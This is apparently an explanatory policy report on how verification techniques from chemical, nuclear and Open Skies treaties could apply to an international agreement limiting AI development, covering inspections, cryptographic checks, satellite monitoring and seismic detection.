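| The OPCW notifies the host | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
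| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after landing |
| The host brings the team to the edge of the site | 36 hours after landing |
| The team gets inside | 108 hours after landing |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it begins, unless the host agrees to more |

Up to 72 of those hours are for negotiating the site's boundary. In total, about five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. During that time they can watch the exits and check departing trucks, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. That concession is reasonable when the evidence is a chemical reactor, but it would be a serious gap in an AI agreement, because an employee could carry the model weights out in a pocket.

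### Why has nobody asked for one?

Optimists say the lack of requests shows that deterrence is working, because a government that might have to open any building within days will not risk keeping a weapons laboratory.

Governments have suspected each other of cheating without requesting an inspection, which counts against this reading. In 2003, an American official told a conference of the treaty's members that Iran had a stockpile of chemical weapons, but the United States did not request an inspection. After the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury, Britain had the OPCW analyze samples taken in England but never demanded access to a Russian laboratory.

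Requesting an inspection is politically risky. It amounts to a public accusation, and it may reveal what the accuser's spies know. The accused may demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can say they have cleared it. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, though nobody can know how many laboratories governments decided not to build because of it. But the longer the right goes unused, the more hostile the first request will look.

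Negotiators on AI could avoid some of this by giving each party a yearly quota of short-notice visits to sites of its choice, including undeclared ones. New START had such a quota, and parties could use it without alleging a violation. A quota would make a visit to a suspicious building look more routine.

### Managed access

Under rules known as managed access, the host of a challenge inspection can limit what the team sees. Its staff may remove papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and switch off instrument readouts. They may restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. In exceptional cases, they may let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

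The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings or rooms at random. If one of a site's 20 secret rooms holds a forbidden laboratory, inspectors who choose five rooms have a 25% chance of picking it. If three rooms hold parts of the laboratory, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 60%. The host can't lower those odds much as long as it learns the choice too late to move anything.

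Under managed access, a host can limit what inspectors see, but it must then make every reasonable effort to settle their question another way. If a room contains a secret radar, for instance, the host might offer samples from the room's drains and air vents.

Covering sensitive equipment works best when the secret and the suspected violation are different objects. In a chemical plant, inspectors can examine the pipes and tanks while a sheet covers a computer. In a data center, the computers are what they need to check. They could count racks and read serial numbers with every screen switched off, but to learn what the chips had computed, they would need a way to examine secret data without seeing it.

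### How to check a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear laboratories have worked on a similar problem for decades. New START didn't require proof that a warhead was real, but a treaty limiting stored warheads would, because otherwise a country could hand over fakes for destruction. A detailed radiation measurement could provide that proof, but it would also reveal how the country designs its weapons.

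One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures an object, compares the result with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The criteria might be that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is of weapons quality, and that there is more than a certain amount. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

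The owner worries that the box stores the secret readings, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to show green. A plain lump of plutonium might meet all the criteria. Comparing the object with the stored radiation pattern of a real warhead would be a stricter test, but both sides would then have to protect a file containing the secret.

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

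The owner sends a beam of neutrons through the object to a grid of detectors on the far side. Different parts of a warhead block different numbers of neutrons, so the counts would normally form a rough picture of the inside. To prevent this, the owner privately loads each detector beforehand with the counts needed to bring a real warhead's total to the same agreed number everywhere:

preloaded counts (N_max − N) + measured counts (N) = N_max

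Suppose N_max is 1,000, and a real warhead lets about 300 neutrons through to one detector and 650 to another. The owner preloads the detectors with counts of about 700 and 350, so both show about 1,000 after the test. Inspectors see a uniform grid with some random noise. If someone has replaced a part so that 400 neutrons reach the first detector, it shows about 1,100. The noise in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000, or 32, so the extra 100 is about three standard deviations.

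An owner with a fake warhead could preload the detectors to match it. To catch this, the inspectors ask for two preloaded sets and randomly assign one to the questioned object and the other to a warhead they have good reason to trust, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. A set preloaded for the fake gives the wrong total if used on the real warhead. A cheater has a one in two chance of passing each round, and about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

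Failed tests do leak information, because the differences show where the object departs from the reference. That punishes a cheater, but it could also expose information about an honest owner's warhead if it is slightly out of position.

In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston tested the method on patterns of aluminum and steel cubes. Patterns that matched the reference gave a nearly uniform result, and the detectors revealed those that had been altered. In 2018 an MIT group tested a related method, which identifies isotopes with high-energy photons, and detected when lead had replaced uranium in a mock weapon. Both experiments support the physics, but neither used a real warhead, and better detectors can't solve the problem of agreeing on a trusted reference.

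### Checking AI work without reading it

An AI company's most valuable secrets are its model weights and the code and methods that produced them. Its data centers also hold customers' data, which the company may have promised to keep private. A government would want to hide any military or intelligence work, and perhaps how much computing power it could mobilize in a crisis.

One proposed answer is a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. It could rerun parts of training, as Baker and colleagues propose. During training, the developer would give inspectors digital fingerprints of its code, data and saved weights. An agreed program on the cluster would later check the files against those fingerprints, rerun the stretch of training that inspectors chose, and report only whether the result matched. Both sides would then watch the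 storage being wiped or destroyed. The parties could run safety tests on the weights the same way and release only a pass or fail.

The cluster could be fairly small. Repeating 1% of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at 40% of full speed could do in about three days. With 100 H100s, it would take 29 days, which is too slow to catch a run that also takes 29 days on 10,000 chips.

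Confidential computing would run the check on the owner's machines. The chip keeps the data encrypted except while an approved program is using it, and signs a statement identifying that program. Nvidia's H100 already has a version of this, but companies designed the technology mainly to protect customers from a dishonest cloud provider. Under a treaty, a government might own the building and could spend months attacking the chips with laboratory equipment.

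Anthropic has also built a prototype, FlashProve, that relies on mathematics instead of sealed hardware. A provider commits to a model and then proves cryptographically that this model produced a given response (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). This could help detect when a developer submits a harmless model for testing and deploys another. Anthropic says such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI.

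*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. If this means that proving a response takes that many times the computing of generating it, proving every response would be impractical. But inspectors could choose one response in a thousand at random, and proving only those would add about 7% to 10% to the total computing. The proof covers only responses that somebody asks about, so it can't show that the same building isn't also training a second model.

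Much of the rest has not been built. No two rival governments have agreed on a trusted cluster or on the program it would run. Chips can give slightly different results when they do the same additions in a different order, so the program would have to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheater might hide changes within that margin. Baker's list of the main preparations still needed in 2023 included methods for checking hardware securely, affordably and without exposing secrets. Baker expected such preparations to reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed.

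### What METR saw at Anthropic

Coe and Vaynman suggest another way around the trade-off, in which a third party sees everything and reveals only whether a state is complying. Each side has to believe that the third party is honest and that its rival's spies have not penetrated it. AI companies have voluntarily begun trying something similar. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was receiving access like an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

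The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was progressing. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR had received scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

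Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. These terms were better than those for an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, though it redacted nothing.

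The access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. After seeing that version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

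Under the chemical treaty, the host hides some things from inspectors, whereas Anthropic showed METR a good deal and hid much of it from everyone else. Anthropic's approach might be enough for a narrow question, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, if everyone trusted the evaluator. It works less well when experts could reasonably answer either 1.3 or 3 from the same evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September against basing safety standards on opaque judgment, since companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify cleanly.

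A rival government would have more reason to object. Beijing could not tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or concealed an awkward fact. METR is also an American organization, and its terms allow the company to refuse requests. A treaty would need inspectors that both governments accept. It should also require a host that withholds something to offer other proof, as the chemical weapons treaty does.

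### Could better analysis make agreement harder?

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better technology may not ease the trade-off between detecting violations and leaking secrets, because better analysis increases both. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size. Analysts could use AI to find an undeclared run in the records of chip use. The same tools might also show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures and information on hiring and publications, the records might show when the next model is due.

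Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying.

The mechanism is plausible, but Daley doesn't measure how quickly leakage grows compared with detection. The loop can also run in reverse. Coe and Vaynman think the INF Treaty became acceptable partly because negotiators narrowed the inspections and found a way to recognize banned missiles without exposing the design of permitted ones.

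Daley's remedy is "filterability," which means designing the monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from all other information and to let the host check what inspectors collected and kept. Even a device that gives only yes-or-no answers needs this. Suppose it reports whether a data center used more than a certain amount of computing last month. If inspectors can choose the amount and keep asking, ten questions that each halve the remaining range will narrow the true figure to about a thousandth of the original range. The parties would have to agree in advance on the questions and how often inspectors may ask them.

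Stored data is harder to control, because the host has to consider both what analysts can learn from it today and what future AI could extract. An agreement could require inspectors to delete records after a year, but the host couldn't verify that the inspectors' government had kept no copy. It would be safer to keep the raw records in the host's country under both sides' seals and let inspectors take away only the answers drawn from them.

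## What may states watch from satellites and aircraft?

States can observe each other by satellite without the permission that on-site inspectors need. Satellites were the main way to check compliance with the first treaties limiting long-range missiles.

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory. Moscow refused, claiming that the flights would be used for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021). American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union anyway, from 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. That August, an American satellite dropped a capsule of film, which an airplane caught in midair. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

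In 1962 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to outlaw spying from space. It dropped the demand a year later, and by then it had its own photographic satellites.

### The clauses of 1972

The SALT negotiators did a lot of research on how to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. They settled on three promises, which appear in Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), reprinted by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. Each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal", consistent with international law. Each also undertakes "not to interfere with" the other's means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Article V of the SALT I Interim Agreement, reprinted by the National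 Academies, contains the same promises in almost the same words.

Moscow had therefore agreed not to obstruct satellite surveillance, which it had recently called espionage. Blinding a satellite with a laser or camouflaging a new silo would break the treaty, but both sides could still hide anything that had no bearing on its limits.

Neither agreement defined "national technical means". This suited the United States, which did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from space until 1978. The reference to international law covered satellites, since no country owns outer space, but it did not protect a spy plane in another country's airspace. The concealment rule exempted existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue.

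A joint commission handled complaints, including those about unintended interference. Soviet officials used it to object to shelters that American crews had put over missile silos while working on them. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, but later made them smaller. SALT II banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification.

### Encrypted test data

During a flight test, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to engineers on the ground. The other side's ships, aircraft and listening posts can pick up the broadcast, and analysts can use it to estimate the weight of the missile's payload.

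SALT II allowed each side to introduce one new type of light intercontinental missile, and it counted an existing missile as new if its size, launch weight or payload capacity changed by more than 5%. If an old missile could carry 1,000 kg, a version that carried 1,060 kg would be a new type, but an analyst whose payload estimate might be off by 10% couldn't tell it from a permitted modification.

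As a compromise, the treaty let each side encrypt its test data except when this "impedes verification", according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. But only the side doing the test knew what the encrypted data contained. Soviet officials asked which measurements the Americans needed. Washington refused to say, because answering would have revealed what the United States could intercept and understand. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the encryption rule. It also called the SS-25 an illegal second new type of missile, while Moscow called it a permitted update of an older one.

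START I replaced the compromise with a near-total ban on concealing test measurements, set out in Article X of the treaty text from the Federation of American Scientists. Each side had to broadcast all its measurements without encrypting them, jamming reception or using a beam too narrow for others to receive. After the flight, it had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and data to help interpret them. Scher and colleagues note that it also had to supply any special equipment needed to play the tapes. Each side could still keep some data secret on up to 11 tests a year.

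This rule was easier to apply because nobody had to prove that a particular encrypted signal impeded verification. It also let each side receive the data without revealing how good its listening posts were.

### Helping the other side look

START I also required each side to bring weapons into view on request. A government could ask to see all the movable heavy bombers at one air base. Crews had to roll them out of their hangars within 12 hours and leave them in the open until 18 hours after the request. The requesting side could therefore time its request so that one of its satellites would pass over while the bombers were outside.

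Missiles on trucks were harder to watch because they survive an attack by hiding. The treaty let them hide, but a base had to keep its launchers in areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. When the other government asked, crews opened the garage roofs and moved the launchers at least halfway out. Each government could make seven requests a year for bombers or mobile missiles. One request could cover up to 10% of the other side's truck-mounted launchers, so a government that used all seven on them could see at most 70% in a year.

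Crews also cut retired bombers into pieces and left them outside for 90 days so that the other side could confirm by satellite that the planes would not fly again.

### The Open Skies Treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989. The resulting Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory.

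Every country had to accept a yearly quota of flights, set roughly by its size. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. A country could fly no more missions than it had to accept, and could not use more than half of another country's quota.

The visitors gave at least 72 hours' notice before arriving. The Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that this was enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise. They submitted a flight plan at least 24 hours before takeoff. The host could ask for changes for reasons such as safety or weather, but it couldn't put any area off limits. It could also insist that the visitors use one of its aircraft.

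The treaty limited the sensors' resolution, which the Government of Canada's copy of the text defines as the smallest gap at which two objects still appear separate.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Still and video cameras | 30 cm |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm |
| Radar | 3 m |

A resolution of thirty centimeters is enough to identify a tank or a fighter aircraft. Experts from other member states could examine each aircraft beforehand to check that its sensors had no sharper resolution than this. The host received a copy of everything the visitors recorded, and any other member could buy one.

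*The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* (Davis, 2021) explains that flights under the treaty were an independent source of intelligence for most members, which had little or no access to satellites. Both superpowers had satellites that could see more than the aircraft could, but aircraft can fly below clouds and don't have to follow a fixed orbit. Since the pictures were not secret, a government could also use them to support an accusation without exposing what its satellites could do.

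### Why the United States and Russia left

Treaty members had flown 1,500 missions by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). By then several disputes had arisen. From 2010 Russia refused flights within 10 kilometers of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty barred flights within that distance of a nonmember's border, and Russia considered the two regions independent countries outside the treaty. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers in total, saying a Polish mission had endangered civilian aircraft. The United States responded in 2017 by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii.

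The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on November 22, 2020, citing Russia's restrictions. The Trump administration also accused Moscow of having "weaponized" the treaty to target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Ten NATO members and two partner countries shared the concern about the restrictions but regretted the American withdrawal.

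Russia worried that American allies would keep giving the United States pictures of Russia. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, Russia asked the remaining members of the Open Skies Treaty to promise not to share the pictures and to allow flights over American bases on their territory. Russia did not get assurances that satisfied it and left the treaty on December 18, 2021. It said the situation had become a threat to its national security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (2021). More than 30 countries remain in the treaty.

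The American complaint about infrastructure is only partly convincing, because Russian satellites could already photograph power plants. Russia's restrictions were real but covered a small part of a very large country. Davis points out that the State Department did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018, eight years after the first restriction.

### What can a satellite show of a data center?

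Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large data center needs rows of chillers or fans on its roof or beside it. Koopmanschap and Barten call this cooling equipment the main feature that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. Satellites can also photograph the substations and power lines that supply a site. Construction usually takes many months, so repeated pictures can reveal a large project well before it opens. These methods stop working for sites below some size.

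Suppose a site's cooling plant can remove 100 megawatts of heat. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, the site could run about 100,000 H100-equivalents. With chips that did twice as much arithmetic per watt, it could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the building might look the same from above.

Infrared pictures can show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, had a thermal camera flown over the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI. The images showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said only 15 were on. But no picture could show whether the chips inside were training a model or answering customers' questions.

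The Memphis flight also shows how much outsiders can now learn without a government's help. The best commercial satellites take pictures about as sharp as Open Skies photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate data centers holding 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government with better satellites and more analysts should be able to find considerably more.

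Smaller countries could use commercial satellite images to check some of what the United States and China told them, but they would depend on whoever controlled the supply. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through a U.S. government program. An AI agreement could avoid this dependence by allowing flights like those under the Open Skies Treaty, which used infrared scanners sharp enough to pick out individual cooling units. But American officials objected when Russia photographed critical infrastructure on Open Skies flights, and flights under an AI agreement would be meant to find power equipment.

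### A non-interference clause for AI

Scher and colleagues adopt the three promises of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in their draft treaty. They acknowledge in the draft's notes that national technical means would not detect every dangerous violation, which is one reason the draft also protects whistleblowers.

China has never had a missile treaty with the United States that bars interference with the other side's monitoring satellites. The nuclear test ban treaty has a similar clause, but neither country has ratified the treaty. Such a clause should still appeal to both, since each would want its own satellites left alone.

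The draft leaves out the exemption for existing construction practices. Without it, a government could argue that an ordinary roof or noise screen over cooling equipment was illegal concealment. It could say the same about the encryption that cloud companies use to protect their customers. But restoring the exemption would let a state that already kept chips in underground military sites continue to do so. Negotiators would probably do better to list what each party must leave visible.

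| Signal | What it could show | Concealment to ban | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant and substations | The largest load a site can support | False roofs, disguised equipment | Screens can have innocent uses |
| Heat | Whether a site is running | Piping heat elsewhere to hide it | Some data centers heat nearby homes |
| Electricity records | Power use over time | False meter readings, unreported generators | The records could help someone attack the grid |
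| Chip shipment records | Where new chips went | False labels, front companies | Customers and prices are trade secrets |

One objection is that clear pictures of cooling plants and substations would also help an enemy bomb them. Baker answers a similar worry about revealing data center locations by pointing out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That is a good answer for declared commercial sites, many of which are already public. A state would lose more by exposing a military data center whose location is still secret.

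An agreement could also copy START I's displays, in which parties left the pieces of retired bombers in the open for 90 days. A party that claimed to have shut a data center could lift the cooling units off the roof and leave them on the ground for the same period. This would show that the building could no longer run a large number of chips, but it would not show what had happened to the chips that used to be there.

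Satellites can't photograph the electricity and shipment records in companies' files, so a promise not to interfere with satellites would not make those records available. The agreement would have to require parties to hand them over, as START I did with tapes of missile test broadcasts. A ban on encryption would suit data centers less well than missile tests, because unencrypted data center traffic could expose customers' private conversations and even model weights, and missile broadcasts contained no customer messages. Scher and colleagues suggest that some parties might instead build on the limited information that cloud companies already collect about their customers' workloads.

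### Would states accept hacking as verification?

Intelligence services would want to see more than cooling plants, and they might learn what a data center's chips were doing by breaking into its computers. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include using satellites to look for hidden sites, but only two list cyber or signals intelligence.

States will probably hack each other's AI companies whether or not a treaty mentions it, but they are unlikely to make hacking a protected right. A satellite can photograph a silo but can't damage it, whereas a hacker who can read a data center's records may also be able to change them, steal model weights or shut down the cooling. The victim could not easily tell whether an intruder had come to verify an agreement or prepare an attack.

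The promise not to interfere would also be hard to apply. A company that fixes a security flaw may unknowingly end a foreign government's access. If that counted as interference, companies would have to leave flaws unfixed, and criminals could use them too.

Governments would more readily accept an agreed feed of power or chip-use data, sent out through equipment that cannot carry commands back in. Each government would know what the other was receiving and could protect the rest of its network as well as it liked. The feed would show only what its sensors measured at declared sites, so intelligence services would still have reason to look for anything the owner had left out.

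## How small a nuclear test, or an AI data center, can be detected from afar?

The right to monitor another country is of limited use if violations are too small to detect. This problem kept underground explosions out of the first nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban on all tests called for on-site inspections. In early 1963, Moscow offered to accept three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept.

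Suspicion on both sides made a compromise harder. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that American opponents of a ban exaggerated how well the Soviet Union could muffle tests in huge caverns, while Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would be spies. The treaty signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where the two countries went on to conduct more than 1,000 tests.

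Better seismology might have helped more than a compromise on the number of inspections. Suppose seismologists had 100 events a year that they couldn't explain, and one of them was a test. Seven random inspections would have a 7% chance of reaching it. If better instruments cut the unexplained events to ten, three inspections would have a 30% chance.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Analysts work out an event's location and depth from when its seismic waves reach different stations. An event 30 kilometers down must be an earthquake, since nobody has drilled even half that deep.

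For shallow events, seismologists look at how the ground moved. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every station is a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a pull. The sliding also produces strong shear waves, which shake the ground sideways, and strong, slow surface waves. An explosion puts more of its energy into pressure waves, which arrive first.

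Looking at different frequencies can also help reveal a small test. On September 14, 1979, an array of seismometers in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and a Soviet test of about half a kiloton. The earthquake dominates the recording between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles per second, but the test stands out as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 cycles per second.

Mining causes far fewer potential false alarms than the size of its blasts would suggest. In the 1990s, mining and construction companies set off a few hundred blasts of more than a kiloton every year. If those had shaken the ground as efficiently as nuclear tests do, they would have caused hundreds of events a year above magnitude 4.5. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, reported that the number of detectable blasts was about 100 times smaller than such predictions. Companies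 usually fire many small charges in sequence, which typically produces a seismic signal 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than one well-buried charge of the same total size. Blasts in a few places shook the ground much more efficiently, and Khalturin and colleagues thought monitors might need to give those places special attention.

### How a legal test could look like a violation

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. To check this from abroad, seismologists had to estimate a bomb's explosive yield from the size of the tremor it caused.

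Seismologists measure tremors by magnitude. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) describes the first magnitude scale, which was made for earthquakes in southern California. It used the logarithm of the largest swing on a standard seismometer, corrected for distance. Each extra unit means ten times as much ground motion at the same distance.

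The United States had published the yields of enough of its own tests to work out a formula for Nevada, according to Evernden and Marsh (1987). Khalturin and colleagues quote that formula and a later one for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. With the yield Y in kilotons, they are:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A permitted Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.08. Someone who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

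The difference arises because the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy of pressure waves, while the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk lets more of it through. American officials subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes to account for this, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. With a correction of 0.2, the 150-kiloton test would still look like about 260 kilotons. A correction of about 0.4 would be needed to give the right answer at that size. In 1984 the Reagan administration said that Soviet testing had probably broken the limit.

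A clue had been available since 1960, when Soviet scientists set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground. Their delegation told American negotiators that the signal matched that of a 5-kiloton explosion at the Nevada site. Albert Latter, who had helped develop the theory of muffled tests, rejected the claim because it came with no supporting details, which left the Americans no way to check it. Khalturin and colleagues find the claim understandable. The two formulas imply that a 0.66-kiloton blast at Semipalatinsk would look like one of about 3 kilotons in Nevada. That accounts for much of the gap, so the Soviet scientists were probably being honest.

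### Measuring the same explosion together

Private scientists made the first breakthrough. In May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that the council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around American and Soviet test sites. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend. By July, American seismologists were in Kazakhstan, where they set up three stations.

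The teams also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried waves. Khalturin and colleagues list a 9-ton explosion in September 1987 with a magnitude of 3.05. The Nevada formula would have given a yield of more than 80 tons for that magnitude. It was never meant for such small blasts, but an overestimate is the expected kind of error.

The governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment. On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and on September 14, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments measured how quickly the cable shortened. To calculate the yield from the shock's speed, scientists had to know the properties of the rock around the bomb,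 but not how seismic waves travel through deeper rock. Seismologists could then compare that yield with the waves their distant stations had recorded.

Soviet scientists also published yields for earlier tests. Ringdal (1989) checked Norwegian recordings against the Soviet figures and confirmed that waves traveling through the Earth's crust, which largely avoid the deeper rock that complicates yield estimates, could give very accurate yields. The 150-kiloton treaty came into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after the two countries signed it. Improved relations were much of the reason, but the joint measurements also gave both governments evidence they had gathered firsthand.

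Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the experiment as an example of rivals cooperating on a dangerous technology. Panda and McKeon propose an expert exchange on AI verification, and recommend preparing the technical work now even if an agreement looks unlikely. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, discuss how to do research on verification that both countries could trust in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

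An AI version could start with one data center in each country. The host would run a harmless training job whose size it knew, while both sides measured power use and network traffic with their own instruments. Each team would estimate the total FLOP before the host revealed it. The exercise would show how large the errors were and whether they differed between American and Chinese chips. The results would be a weaker guide to how well the instruments work when a host tries to deceive them, so the teams would also need to test attempts at cheating.

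### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit nuclear explosions of any size. It is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. The organization preparing for the treaty has built most of the sensor network anyway.

| Sensors | Planned stations | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
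| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at about half the stations, radioactive gases |

About nine in ten of these stations are running. Seismic stations can show that something exploded, but a large chemical explosion could look the same. Only radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive xenon is especially useful because it doesn't react with rock and can seep out of the ground. Its most useful form loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so stations have only a few weeks to detect it.

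The network's seismic stations detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out from 2006 to 2017. They detected the first even though its magnitude was only about 4.1 and many stations were still unfinished. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with a release from North Korea. After the 2013 test, almost two months passed before xenon reached a station in Japan. For several of the other tests, radioactive evidence was missing or unclear.

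Estimating the yields of North Korea's tests was harder than detecting the tests. For the 2006 test, the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 0.3 kilotons and the Nevada formula about 1.7. For the magnitude 6.1 test of 2017, they give about 160 and 490 kilotons. *On the Transportability of Ms Versus Yield Relationships* (Patton and Randall, 2014) notes that for North Korean tests, a formula based on surface waves in Nevada gives about twice the yield that pressure waves do. No one has done a joint experiment in North Korea. Seismologists are still refining the Soviet formulas too. *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) uses the announced yields of nuclear blasts that the Soviet Union set off for purposes such as engineering.

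### Small tests and muffled ones

The treaty organization says its network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more. It can detect smaller tests in some regions, especially with data from other stations. Ringdal calculated in 1989 that a single Norwegian array could detect explosions of 100 tons or less at Semipalatinsk if the bomb was packed tightly in rock and background noise was normal.

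An explosion in a large cavity makes a much weaker seismic signal. American opponents of a test ban claimed that this could reduce the signal 300-fold. When the United States tried it in Mississippi in 1966, with a 0.38-kiloton device, the reduction was about 70-fold, which would lower the magnitude by about 1.8.

Khalturin and colleagues estimate that a fully muffled 5-kiloton test would register only magnitude 3 to 3.5. The Semipalatinsk formula gives the same magnitude for an ordinary buried explosion of roughly 10 to 50 tons. Earthquakes also become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so analysts have to distinguish a weaker signal from more earthquakes. But muffling a test of several kilotons would be a major engineering project, and gas or a satellite photograph could still reveal it. No country is known to have fully muffled a test that large.

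Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small nuclear tests, with explosions near or below the network's detection limit. Von Hippel and colleagues say that Washington has offered no evidence for the alleged Russian tests and only ambiguous seismic evidence for the Chinese ones.

In February 2026, the State Department made a more specific charge, that China had carried out a small test on June 22, 2020. An American official later put the event's magnitude at 2.75. China denied the accusation. The treaty organization said its station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but that nobody could determine their cause from those data alone.

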